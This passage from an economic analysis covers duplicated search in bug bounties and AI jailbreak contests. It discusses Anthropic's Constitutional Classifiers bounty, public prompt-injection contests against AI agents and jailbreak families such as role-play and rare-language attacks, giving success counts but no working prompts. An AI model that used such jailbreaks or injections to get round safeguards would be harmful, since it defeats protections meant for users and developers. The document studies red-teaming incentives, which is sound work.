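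Competition for the prize pushes some searchers towards other boxes, but not enough of them. The selfish searchers in the third row also earn less, about 7.5% of the prize each, compared with 10.4% without pooling. The 60% figure assumes that all the searchers choose at random with the same odds. They could do better if they had a way to take different roles. With a coordinator, pooling helps, and seven people can do slightly better than eight who follow their own clues.

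These are exact calculations for a simple model, which Nakajima did not test on people or AI systems. The effect depends on weak evidence. If each clue is still right 20% of the time but there are many more boxes and searchers, the false clues are spread over many boxes while the true ones all point to the same box, so the pooled recommendation is almost always right. Opening a box settles whether the prize is there, whereas trying one role-play prompt reveals little about whether others would work. Some repetition is therefore more useful in searching for jailbreaks than in searching boxes.

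A larger crowd may rely less heavily on a shared hint. In *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)*, Alpern and Broom (2026) study searchers at a junction who share the same unreliable satnav. Anyone who takes a wrong road returns and chooses again, and the first to arrive split the prize. With five searchers and four roads, searchers follow the satnav on 53% of their choices when it is right half the time, and on 78% when it is right three-quarters of the time. They always follow it more often than it is right, but the gap shrinks toward zero as the number of searchers grows. If a hint about an attack family is right 70% of the time, about 30% of a very large group of such searchers would look elsewhere.

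### How much coverage selfish search can lose

The coverage lost to duplicated search is limited. If N searchers share the same information, each can search one place and is sure to find what is there, and joint finders split the prize, then the best possible coverage is at most 2 − 1/N times the coverage in any equilibrium. Nakajima gives a short proof and credits the bound to Gairing's 2009 work on covering games, which are related to a broader class that Vetta analysed in 2002. For two searchers the limit is 1.5, and the example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 comes close to it, at 1/0.7 = 1.43.

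A simpler argument shows why selfish searchers get at least half the best coverage when each settles on one place. They may leave empty some places that the best plan would search. No searcher would gain by moving to one of these places, so each is worth at most what any searcher already expects to win. There are no more of these places than searchers, so together they are worth at most the searchers' combined winnings, which equal the coverage the searchers achieve. The searchers therefore miss at most as much as they cover.

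Crowding reduces coverage most when one place is much more attractive than the others. Suppose eight people are looking for a flaw that is in one family with probability 50% and in each of eight others with probability 6.25%. If all of them search the likeliest family, each expects 6.25% of the prize and would expect no more from searching another family alone, so nobody has a reason to move. Coverage is then 50%, when it would be nearly 94% if each person searched a different family, including the likeliest one. The loss is much smaller in other cases, such as that of the 20 people who all tried role-play, who lost only about a tenth of the best possible coverage.

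The same question arises when scientists choose research problems for the credit they hope to win. *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2011) models this choice, and *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* (Carmon, Fosli and Gruver, 2018) gives a worst-case ratio of 2 in that model for researchers of equal ability. The later paper also proves that the ratio falls below 1.5 if researchers dislike being scooped, because fear of losing a race makes popular problems less attractive. In the example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the two searchers could settle into separate families if losing the race felt as bad as losing about 15% of the prize.

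The bound assumes that the reward for a flaw is proportional to its social value, so a developer that pays the same for a trivial jailbreak as for a dangerous one could lose far more than half of the possible benefit. It also assumes that searchers pursue their own interests. When Nakajima's eight searchers all follow the group's recommendation, a coordinator could find the prize 2.24 times as often as they do, which exceeds the bound of 1.875 for eight selfish searchers. Finally, the bound treats the number of searchers as fixed, so even a search with perfect coverage may involve too many people.

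### Failures that nobody else sees

Searchers who can try more than once can correct a bad start. If the two searchers don't find the flaw in role-play, both know it must be in rare languages and look there next. They always find it eventually, but they need 2.6 searches on average instead of 2, and a flaw in rare languages stays open longer.

Independent searchers may do better if they can watch each other. *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure* (Chatterjee and Evans, 2004) models two firms that repeatedly choose between two research projects and can see each other's past choices. The firms choose efficiently if the projects differ only in their chance of being the right one, but they may duplicate each other's work too much or too little if the projects also differ in cost. Bounty hunters usually cannot see where their rivals have looked, so they lack the information that the efficient result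 depends on.

Akcigit and Liu (2013), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, drop that assumption and study failures that firms keep secret. Two firms begin a risky line of research that may turn out to be a dead end. A firm that discovers this switches to a safer project. It doesn't tell its rival, because it gains if the rival keeps pursuing the dead end. The rival may then go on spending money to learn what the first firm already knows.

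Firms can also make the opposite error and abandon a line of research that would have succeeded. A firm that has found nothing and seen no success from its rival may suspect that the rival has already hit a dead end, and so give up. In this model, the less productive firm gives up first.

Searchers can waste effort in the same place even if nobody deliberately hides failures. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the flaw is in role-play, and if it is, a week's search there has a 50% chance of finding it. Two people each search role-play for a week and fail. Anyone who knew about both failures would lower the probability that the flaw is there to 37% and look elsewhere. But each searcher knows only about their own failure and puts the probability at 54%, so both still think role-play is the more likely family.

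Akcigit and Liu assume that failures stay hidden but successes become public, as when a firm takes out a patent. Under secrecy rules such as Anthropic's, successes may stay hidden too, so a later searcher may spend weeks on a family of vulnerabilities that the developer has already repaired.

A little coordination could prevent much of this duplication. *Duplicative search* (Matros and Smirnov, 2016) models two rivals who look for treasure on an island over several periods. Competition uses up the entire value of the prize if they cannot avoid searching the same ground. But with even a limited ability to avoid it, they search the whole island and both expect to profit, provided the island is small enough.

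### Searchers who use the same AI model

People who have never met may try the same attack because they asked the same AI model for ideas. Nakajima models this by assuming that each searcher uses a common clue with probability c and an independent clue otherwise. Searchers who use the common clue all succeed or fail together, so they count as one searcher.

The same calculation applies to the 20 people from the opening section, who each had a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw. Suppose each person takes an attack from the shared model with probability c and otherwise thinks of their own, and both kinds of attack work one time in ten. The chance that all 20 fail is very close to 0.9 × (1 − 0.1(1 − c))²⁰ unless c is near zero. As before, the table counts finders who go unpaid as surplus.

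| Chance of using the shared attack | Chance that anyone finds the flaw | Equivalent number of independent searchers | Average number of surplus finders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 20 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 68% | 11 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 40% | 5 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 19% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 10% | 1 | 1.9 |

An average of two people find the flaw in every row, because each person's chance of success is the same throughout. But as copying increases, people become more likely to succeed or fail together. When everyone uses the shared attack, the developer receives no reports nine times in ten and 20 reports of the same flaw the rest of the time.

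Copying also makes agreement a poor guide to where the flaw is. In one of Nakajima's examples, searchers copy a common source 40% of the time. Six of the eight clues name one box and two name another, yet the box with two clues is slightly more likely to contain the prize. The six matching clues probably came from the common source, which is usually wrong, while the other two are more likely to have come from separate sources. If several AI tools built on the same model all recommend role-play attacks, their agreement may therefore be little better evidence than a single recommendation.

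With enough copying, pooling information can become worthwhile. Pooling gives up the variety that comes from people following independent clues, but copying leaves less of that variety to lose. In the 16-box example, once searchers copy more than about 79% of the time, they do better by pooling their clues and competing for the prize than by each following their own.

Sprague (2026) warns in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that people who rely on the same few AI models will share the same blind spots. She argues that running one model a hundred times gives variations of one kind, whereas thousands of human researchers bring starting points that no model has. Sprague is the chief executive of HackerOne, which makes its money from those researchers, and she gives no figures on how much their findings overlap.

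Her point about human researchers is also a reason to expect less overlap when they use AI. Two people with the same model may give it different instructions, point it at different products, and run it in different harnesses (the software that determines which tools a model can use and how many attempts it makes). A specialist in rare languages will probably ask for attacks that a newcomer would not think of, and will notice when a failed attempt came close. Even identical prompts can produce different attacks. All of this lowers c, and duplicate reports from AI tools in software bounties provide some indirect evidence of how much.

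How often searchers use a shared attack affects whether a developer can make up for copying by attracting more people. Twenty independent searchers find the flaw 88% of the time. Matching that rate would take about 40 people if they used the shared attack half the time, and about 400 if they used it 95% of the time.

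## What do software bounties show about duplicates, and do limits on reports help?

Data from software bounties show what happens when far more people search at once. In spring 2020, the pandemic left many security workers unemployed or on leave, and the number of people sending reports to Bugcrowd was 72% higher than in the previous spring. Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues (2022) obtained the platform's records for *The Simple Economics of an External Shock*. The records cover both public and invitation-only bounties.

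The records separate invalid, paid and duplicate reports, which most published figures mix. An invalid report describes no genuine flaw within the bounty's scope. Among valid reports, Bugcrowd classes the first report of each flaw as paid and later ones as duplicates. The table covers March to May of each year, and its invalid and duplicate counts are each the difference between two published totals.

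| Reports to Bugcrowd, March to May | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 21,157 | 53,098 | 30,955 |
| Invalid reports | 11,632 | 27,234 | 20,760 |
| Duplicate reports | 6,081 | 21,632 | 6,374 |
| First reports (distinct flaws) | 3,444 | 4,232 | 3,821 |
| Duplicates for each distinct flaw | 1.8 | 5.1 | 1.7 |

Duplicates more than tripled between 2019 and 2020, while the number of distinct flaws rose by 23%. The influx may have contributed little to that rise, because the number of distinct flaws had grown by 21% the year before.

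The crowding was worst in the public bounties. Most newcomers had no invitations to private ones, and the number of active public bounties grew only from 118 to 131. Valid reports to public bounties rose by about 12,000, from 5,417 to 17,429, but the number of distinct flaws rose by only 36, from 1,109 to 1,145. The number of active private bounties nearly doubled, from 271 to 517, and the number of distinct flaws found there rose by about 750, or 32%.

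Inexperience probably made the crowding worse. Over all of 2020, people who had joined Bugcrowd that year were first with only 7% of their valid reports, compared with 48% for those who had joined in 2017. This gap overstates the effect of experience, because the least successful of the 2017 group had already left and the rest were more likely to have invitations to less crowded bounties.

The average payment for a valid report fell by 66%, to $122. A year later, the people who had joined during the influx sent 89% fewer reports, compared with a second-year drop of 43% to 62% for earlier cohorts. The free-entry model predicts that people will leave when their expected winnings fall, but many of these researchers had presumably also gone back to their jobs.

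Zrahia and colleagues estimate that researchers could have found more than twice as many distinct flaws in spring 2020 if companies had opened new bounties as fast as new researchers arrived. They assume that the new targets would have had plenty of flaws that the newcomers could find, which nobody can check. Still, the difference between public and private bounties suggests that the extra researchers had too few targets.

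The duplicate rate depends heavily on whether it is measured against all reports or only valid ones. On Bugcrowd, duplicates made up 29% of all reports and 64% of valid ones in spring 2019. Two years later, their share of all reports had fallen to 21%, mainly because invalid reports had multiplied, while their share of valid ones was 63%. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30–40% of bounty submissions, which is close to Bugcrowd's share of all reports and far below its share of valid ones.

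### Do larger bounties bring in more flaws?

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, published the first estimate of how strongly reports respond to money. They used more than 3,800 monthly observations of bounties on HackerOne from August 2014 to January 2020, covering over 50,000 valid reports. After they controlled for the age of each bounty, how quickly the company fixed flaws and several other differences, doubling the bounty was associated with about half an extra valid report a month. The median company received four a month. The elasticity, the percentage change in reports for each 1% change in the bounty, was therefore between 0.1 and 0.2.

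Sridhar and Ng conclude that the researchers have largely non-financial motives, but they say their estimate is probably too low because they could not account for the severity of the flaws. They corrected for the possibility that a large number of reports slows repairs, but made no similar correction for the bounty itself. Months with larger payments may have differed in other ways.

Google's increase in rewards in July 2024 gives a cleaner test. The maximum payment for the most sensitive products rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while the lowest tier stayed the same. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July, using 957 vulnerabilities left after Google's staff removed duplicates. Flaws of high or critical severity rose from 9.9 to 15.3 a month (55%), while the average payment for them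 more than tripled. That is an elasticity of 0.24, not far above Sridhar and Ng's estimate.

For flaws in the most sensitive products, the elasticity was 7.24. This estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 32), but even the lower end is many times the estimate for severe flaws in general. Two other Google bounties that kept their old rewards had no significant increase. The higher rewards did not bring in more newcomers each month, but a few of the new researchers were unusually productive, and existing participants also found more of the most valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues warn that other events in the same months could have contributed.

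The elasticity of discovery can be low even when searchers respond strongly to money. In the earlier free-entry example, raising the bounty from 25.6 to 50 more than doubles the number of searchers, but the chance of finding the flaw rises only from 90% to 99%. The elasticity is about 0.1 because nearly all the extra searchers find what someone else would have found. Raising the bounty from 15 to 25.6 increases the chance from 58% to 90%, so the elasticity is about 0.8.

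Wang and colleagues tentatively suggest that searchers had already found most of the easier flaws but neglected the hardest ones, which would make the Google results fit this pattern. A higher bounty would then mostly produce duplicate reports of easy flaws and new discoveries of hard ones. The duplicates that Google's staff removed would help test this explanation, because they should have increased most where the number of distinct flaws increased least.

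Older bounty programs tend to receive fewer reports. Sridhar and Ng found that programs at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th, a large drop given a median of four. As in the earlier example with three flaws, a reward that was high enough at first can become too low once people have found the easy flaws.

### The surge in AI-assisted reports

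In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained that AI-assisted reports had made the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". He blamed "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. In the full announcement, reproduced in LinuxBot's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*, he added that maintainers were spending their time forwarding reports or explaining that they had fixed the flaw a week or a month before.

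The model of copied attacks predicts this pattern when many people rely on a shared source of ideas. Torvalds gave no count of the duplicates, so we can't tell from his complaint how often the tools find the same bugs. The kernel's maintainers responded by adding documentation for AI-assisted reports and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, by switching to public handling. If a report is public, the next person with the same tool can see that someone has already sent it.

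AI tools made it easy to send the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations, plausible reports of flaws that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, called these reports "AI slop". In January 2026 he ended curl's bounty and stopped taking reports through HackerOne, hoping to remove the incentive for bad reports without losing the best researchers. The alternative channels worked poorly, and in *curl security reporting moves back to Hackerone* (2026) he announced a return to the platform in February, still without paying for reports.

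By April, Stenberg no longer considered slop a problem. Reports had become more frequent and better, often with help from AI, and his team was confirming a larger share of them as vulnerabilities than in 2024. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, put the rate of reports at a little over twice the 2025 rate. The team had three confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. Two months later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, counted eighteen, up from thirteen a week earlier.

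Ending the bounty may have discouraged slop, but it is a poor explanation for the rise in genuine findings. AI tools were improving at the same time, and Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026) dates what he calls "high quality chaos" to around March. Curl's experience also doesn't show that payment is unnecessary, because nobody knows how many flaws researchers would have found if the bounty had continued.

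Many reports that curl rejects still have some value. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of vulnerability reports to curl described an ordinary bug, a real coding mistake that does not endanger security. Of 45 findings from an AI-based scanner, Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, confirmed five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. Counting invalid reports would classify 40 of the 45 as failures, although 36 of those identified bugs the maintainers could fix.

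Larger organisations have also seen their queues grow. In May, GitHub security engineer Jarom Brown said that reports without proof of real security impact were inundating his team, according to Help Net Security. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reports that Bugcrowd's queue grew 334% over three weeks. That figure combines invalid reports, duplicates and new flaws, so it measures the triage team's workload but is weak evidence of whether people are finding more flaws.

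Invalid reports can cause more duplicates by delaying repairs. As Sridhar and Ng point out, other people can keep finding a flaw until the company fixes it. Suppose an average of one more person finds a flaw each month. If triage and repair take one month, the company can expect one duplicate, but if a flood of bad reports stretches that to three months, it can expect three. According to Shubham Shah, a co-founder of the security company Assetnote, reviews of legitimate reports were already taking far longer. Help Net Security quotes him as saying he could not see himself continuing to send original research to some of the bounties he had contributed to for a decade.

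### Proof requirements, caps, deposits and fees

Bounty platforms and the companies that use them have responded by making reports harder to send. Oyama and colleagues list all the rules in the table except Apple's cap on open reports and the fee at Firedancer, software for running the Solana blockchain. The last two columns give each rule's expected effects, which nobody appears to have measured.

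| Rule | Examples | Effect on invalid reports | Effect on duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working proof | GitHub requires a demonstration of each flaw | Strong, since a flaw that doesn't exist has no working proof | Slight, since each finder can supply a proof |
| Cap on reports | Immunefi allows new members one report a day until their first paid one; Apple limits open reports | Strong against bulk senders | Slight, unless one person sends many |
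| Track record | Sherlock withholds payment from people with too few valid reports; Node.js blocked newcomers with no record on HackerOne | Strong, but also keeps out skilled newcomers | Moderate, through fewer participants |
| Refundable deposit | Cantina keeps the deposit for spam and returns it for honest mistakes | Strong if staff can recognise spam | Slight, if an honest duplicate counts as an honest mistake |
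| Non-refundable fee | Firedancer charges 1 SOL, a unit of Solana's currency, for each report | Depends on the size of the fee | Discourages people who suspect that they are late |

Identity checks make it harder for a banned sender to return under another name. They matter more now that platforms such as Bugcrowd permanently ban people who send low-effort reports in bulk.

A deposit can be small and still deter spam. Suppose an AI-written report has a 1% chance of earning $1,000 and costs almost nothing to produce, so sending it is worth about $10. If the platform requires a $20 deposit and keeps it when the report is worthless, the sender can expect to lose about $10. The same deposit costs a careful researcher $1 per report on average if the platform wrongly treats 5% of their reports as spam, whereas a nonrefundable $20 fee would cost both senders $20 per report.

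A fee would have to be much larger to reduce duplicates. In the free-entry example, a bounty of $50,000 attracts 50 people when 23 would be efficient. Each has a one-in-ten chance of finding something to report, so a fee of about $9,500 per report would add $950 to the expected cost of searching and cut the number of searchers to 23. Lowering the bounty to $25,600 would have the same effect, and the developer's net cost would be $23,000 either way.

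Unlike the lower bounty, the fee can discourage someone who has already found a flaw from reporting it. A finder who sees less than a 19% chance of being first would expect to lose money by reporting, and may say nothing. Most of the missing reports would be duplicates, but a few would have been the developer's only warning. Letting finders check for duplicates before paying the fee would reduce this risk.

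Proof requirements can also suppress genuine reports. Oyama and colleagues describe how GitGuardian, which looks for leaked passwords and keys, reported leaked private keys to several bounty programs. Triage staff asked for proof that the keys could do harm and closed the reports without payment, even though getting that proof would have required an attack.

### The race against attackers

In the free-entry model, society gains nothing when one searcher wins a prize that another would have won, but it matters a great deal if the other searcher is a criminal. Suppose ten researchers and ten attackers are looking for the same flaw, and each is equally likely to find it first. An eleventh researcher has a 4.8% chance of being first. Half of that chance is taken from other researchers, who would have reported the flaw anyway, and half from attackers, who would have used it. His search therefore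 lowers the attackers' chance of being first by 2.4 percentage points, even if he ends up sending a duplicate.

*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) models the race between researchers and attackers to find severe software flaws. A software vendor first decides when to release its product and how much to pay for severe and minor flaws. Expert researchers and attackers then decide how hard to look for the severe ones. A researcher who finds a flaw first receives the bounty and some reputation, while an attacker who finds it first exploits it.

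A higher bounty makes researchers search harder and reduces the attackers' chance of winning. Under the conditions where paying for flaws makes sense, a bounty always raises the vendor's expected profit. In an invitation-only bounty, the vendor profits most by inviting fewer expert researchers than the expected number of attackers. In the model, a vendor with a bounty also releases its product earlier, but Gal-Or and colleagues caution that in practice this depends on whether the vendor can check reports and deploy repairs quickly enough. They look for the best policy for the vendor, which may differ from the best policy for society.

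In this model the vendor pays nothing to process reports, and researchers pay nothing to take part beyond the effort of searching. Oyama and colleagues add both costs to find out whether rules against spam help the vendor. They work with a version in which a researcher's chance of being first is

(1/s) × (own effort)/(average effort of rivals)

where s is the number of expert researchers and attackers together. Someone who searches as hard as the average rival has a 1/s chance of winning, and someone who searches twice as hard has double that chance. In their main example, the cost of searching equals the square of a researcher's effort.

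In the model, the rules are a participation cost, such as the time needed to prepare a proof or the risk of losing a deposit. Researchers join until the expected gain from searching, minus the cost of their effort, equals this participation cost. Attackers don't face it because they never send reports.

### When the rules drive researchers away

The main example in Oyama and colleagues' paper has ten attackers and an even chance that a severe flaw remains at release. If attackers find it first, the vendor loses 30. The bounty is 20.46, and a valid report also earns a researcher reputation worth 10. Oyama and colleagues then raise the participation cost from 0.1285 to 0.1750 to cut the number of experts from 25.8 to 8.8. The table gives the results, some calculated from their published figures. The attackers' chance of finding the flaw first assumes that the flaw exists.

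| | Before the stricter rules | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expert researchers | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Effort of each expert | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Total effort of experts | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Attackers' chance of being first | 58% | 81% |
| Expected damage from attacks | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| Expected bounty payments | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Damage and bounties together | 13.1 | 14.3 |

The remaining experts search harder because they have fewer rivals, but not nearly enough to make up for those who left. If processing reports cost nothing, the rules would leave the vendor worse off by 1.18.

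Oyama and colleagues assume that the number of reports rises in proportion to the experts' total effort, and that each unit of effort creates a triage cost of β. The rules reduce total effort by about 5.6, which saves the vendor about 5.6β in triage. They lower the vendor's total cost only if this saving exceeds the 1.18 they add to its other costs, so β must be above about 0.211. At β = 0.20 the total cost rises slightly, from 14.95 to 15.01, and at β = 0.40 it falls from 16.80 to 15.75.

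Oyama and colleagues chose these illustrative numbers to match the examples in the earlier model. The threshold is not a cost in dollars, so a vendor could not compare it with its own accounts. Across 14 sets of assumptions, it ranged from 0.118 to 1.92 and was higher when attacks did more damage. In five of the sets, the stricter rules drove out every expert at the original bounty.

In the main example, attackers win the race more than half the time even before the rules change, but in reality they exploit only a few per cent of published vulnerabilities. If their chance of winning is instead between 5% and 50%, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20. Attackers and researchers may also be looking for different flaws, so having fewer researchers would do less harm than the model predicts.

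A bigger omission is that the model contains no worthless reports. Every report comes from an expert's search and takes the same time to triage, so the rules can save triage time only by driving experts away. Platforms introduced the rules to stop spam from people who had found nothing, and the model leaves out that benefit. The result is a warning about the harm the rules could do, but it cannot settle whether GitHub or Immunefi was right to adopt them. A filter that stopped only worthless reports would save triage time without losing any researchers, but GitGuardian's experience suggests that such filters are hard to build.

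The results so far hold the bounty at 20.46, which the vendor set without considering triage costs. If the vendor instead chooses the best bounty after every change, the stricter rules never help it in the main example. A vendor with too many researchers can save money by lowering the bounty, whereas the rules drive researchers away without reducing the bounty paid to those who stay. At β = 0.20, the vendor responds to the rules by raising the bounty from 17.3 to 19.7, but the number of experts still falls from 15.0 to 6.3 and the vendor's total cost rises from 14.56 to 14.99.

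Stricter rules can help, however, when people would take part even without a bounty, because the vendor cannot cut the bounty below zero. Curl's position looks similar, since its reports more than doubled in 2026 even though it had stopped paying for them in January. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that the surge followed the spread of AI tools and was not caused by changes in bounties. A vendor in curl's position may have to choose between accepting the workload and adopting rules that some good researchers will dislike.

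Oyama and colleagues argue that society loses more than the vendor when researchers leave, because the vendor's saving on bounties is only a transfer, while the extra damage is a real loss. However, researchers in their model join until they just break even, so the effort and trouble of taking part offset the bounties and reputation they win. When they leave, society is spared that effort and trouble too. Society therefore loses more than the vendor only if attacks also harm people outside the company, such as its users. Attacks often do, but the calculation does not include this harm.

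A platform could easily miss the damage, because the average researcher becomes more successful. In the main example, the chance that any one expert is first rises from 1.7% to 2.3% after the rules change. The vendor can compare its savings with the most it could lose to attacks, since attackers can pick up no more severe flaws than researchers have stopped reporting. If stricter rules save $60,000 in triage and bounties, and an attack would cost the vendor $50,000, the rules have certainly helped it if the number of valid severe reports falls by one. If the number falls by two, the answer is uncertain, because attacks could cost $100,000 but attackers may never find either flaw.

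### What carries over to AI models

None of these figures measures search on AI models, but the pandemic results probably apply most directly. Extra searchers found few new flaws in the public bounties, where the number of targets hardly grew. The leading AI developers offer only a handful of models, and both of the large jailbreak bounties concentrate on biology. If many newcomers arrived with similar methods, they would probably submit many duplicates unless the developers also opened new areas to search. However, jailbreaks might be harder to exhaust than code flaws, so the newcomers could find more than the new searchers did in 2020.

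AI tools may produce fewer identical reports about hosted models than about Linux. Everyone who runs the same tool on the kernel gives it the same public source code, and the flaw is in a fixed place. People attacking a hosted model cannot read its code, and both the tool and the model can respond differently each time. Many of their prompts could still belong to one attack family, however. A triage team would then face a harder version of Torvalds's problem, because it could not dismiss a duplicate by pointing to an earlier repair.

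The race against attackers also changes when a model is hosted, because attackers need an account. The developer can make their work harder by monitoring use and closing accounts, but this will hinder bounty hunters too unless registered ones are exempt. For models that anyone can download, attackers have the same freedom as in ordinary software, and a burdensome reporting process would mostly deter people who want to help.

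A proof requirement is easier to enforce for jailbreaks than for software bugs, since the developer can run a reported prompt many times automatically. But a reviewer who tries a prompt only a few times may reject a jailbreak that works once in a hundred attempts, even though an attacker who can easily repeat the prompt needs only one success.

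## How much duplication is there in searches of AI models?

To judge whether people searching AI models duplicate one another's work too much, one would need to measure five things:

- the effort each searcher spends, including on attacks that fail
- the attack families they try
- the number of distinct weaknesses they find
- the overlap between searchers, in what they try as well as what they find
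- the value of the fixes that follow

Developers and contest organisers have published a good deal about effort and successes, but much less about overlap.

### A bounty that nobody fully won

In January 2025 Anthropic reported on a bounty for its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter the text going into and coming out of a model (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The company received 800 applications and invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak that would make Claude answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak got Claude to answer. An answer counted if its score was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards.

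Only 183 of the 405 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and were blocked by the filters at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimated their hours from usage logs, calibrated against the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. Their best estimate is 4,720 hours, or about 26 per active participant, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Leaving out prompts that arrived too fast for a person to type changed the estimate by less than 150 hours, so automated tools probably accounted for little of the time. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's own summary, gives a more cautious figure of over 3,000 hours during the two-month search.

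The participants sent 113 reports. Anthropic removed those that were invalid, off-topic or replaced by a later version, which left 85. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. Anthropic paid $95,000, including almost $3,000 for completed surveys. The bounties therefore came to about $20 per hour of searching, or between $12 and $28 given the uncertainty about hours.

The reports clearly overlapped to some extent. More than 30 contained answers to the easiest question, and four contained answers to the hardest. Together, the participants extracted answers to all ten questions, although no single report contained them all. Two approaches dominated the most severe reports, and both worked mainly by exploiting the grading scheme. Much of this overlap therefore concerned a weakness in the contest that an attacker would have no reason to exploit. One report that first looked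 like a universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a mistake in how Anthropic had deployed the filters, which was well worth finding.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public, from 3 to 10 February 2025 according to The Decoder. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels and earned a total of $55,000. One used a universal jailbreak, another a borderline-universal one, and two used several separate jailbreaks. These totals don't show whether the four teams exploited the same weakness.

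The two programmes allow a very rough estimate of what it costs to find a universal jailbreak. If participants' time is worth $50 an hour, the average search in the invited bounty cost about $1,300. In the public challenge, 339 participants found one universal jailbreak, or two counting the borderline one, a success rate of 0.3% to 0.6%. At that cost and success rate, asking even one randomly chosen person to search would be worthwhile only if the discovery were worth at least roughly $220,000 to $440,000 to society.

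That person would need a 2.6% chance of winning a $50,000 prize to break even, which is more than four times the higher success rate. A prize of that size would therefore mainly attract people who expect to do much better than average or who enjoy the work. However, participants in a week-long challenge probably spent less time than those in a two-month bounty, so the true cost could be several times lower. The two programmes also set different tasks.

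Anthropic's later tests collected better information on effort. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes red-teaming in which participants tried to find universal jailbreaks for eight questions and reported how long they had spent developing each one they submitted. The researchers counted only the prompts of participants whose requests the filters refused more than 5% of the time, because others might have been using the access for something else. This could also exclude a skilled attacker who rarely triggers the filters. The development times leave out people who searched for weeks and submitted nothing, who may account for most of the duplicated search.

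### Thousands of people attacking the same agents

Far more people have entered public contests to attack AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email. Zou, Lin and colleagues ran one for a month in spring 2025 on a platform belonging to the security company Gray Swan AI, and describe it in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The $171,800 prize pool rewarded the total number of successes, speed, and being the first to break a target.

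Attacks succeeded against every model in each of the contest's 44 scenarios. The 968 combinations of model and scenario averaged 64 successful attacks each. If the organisers had needed only one per combination, more than 98% of the successful attacks would have been surplus.

The organisers used some of the repetition by selecting up to five attacks per combination for a 4,700-attack test of later models. The prize for total successes also encouraged people to keep attacking targets that had already been broken. Much of the surplus may therefore be due to the contest's rules, and would have occurred even if participants could have seen one another's work.

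*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor contest on the same platform, with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. These counts exclude exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, so they don't measure how often people sent identical text. The prize money came to about $86 per participant in both contests.

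Of about 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% succeeded. They broke all 37 scenarios included in the contest's final results, with about 45 successes per scenario, so many of the successes were repeats. Of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% succeeded. Those 60 or so successes covered 13 scenarios, and it is unknown whether more effort would have broken the other 24.

Some contests give everyone the same problems to test their skills, so repeated solutions are expected. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analyse a ten-day event that HackerOne ran with Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company. Its 217 active entrants solved 11 challenges a total of 1,772 times, so more than 99% of the solutions repeated an earlier one. Of the 170 teams that opened the hardest challenge, 74 solved it. If each team had an independent 44%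 chance, four would have been enough for a 90% chance that at least one solved it, and a developer looking for flaws would have little use for the other 166.

The table shows which of the measurements each study provides.

| Study | Effort | Attack families | Successes | Overlap between searchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | About 4,720 hours by 183 active people | Range of techniques, from a survey | 85 relevant reports, none of them universal | Number of reports that answered each question |
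| Zou and colleagues | About 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people | Groups of similar attacks | Over 62,000 | Groups of similar attacks, not traced to individual people |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 271,588 attempts by 464 people | 27 strategies, with the number of uses | 8,648 without exact copies | Number of people behind five groups of similar attacks |
| Bozdemir and colleagues | 2,116 sessions by 217 active entrants | Types of challenge | 1,772 solutions to 11 challenges | Number of teams that solved each challenge |

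None of these studies measures the value of the fixes that followed, so none measures the full social return on search. They can show that the search produced many more successes than a developer needed, but not whether the search as a whole was worth its cost.

### Do different people find the same attacks?

The number of participants in a contest overstates the number of independent searchers. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of attempts and successes. Economists often summarise such concentration as the number of equally active participants that would produce it. That number would be about 64 if activity were spread evenly within the top 50 and within the other 414. The true number is probably lower, because the top 50 are unlikely to have been equally active.

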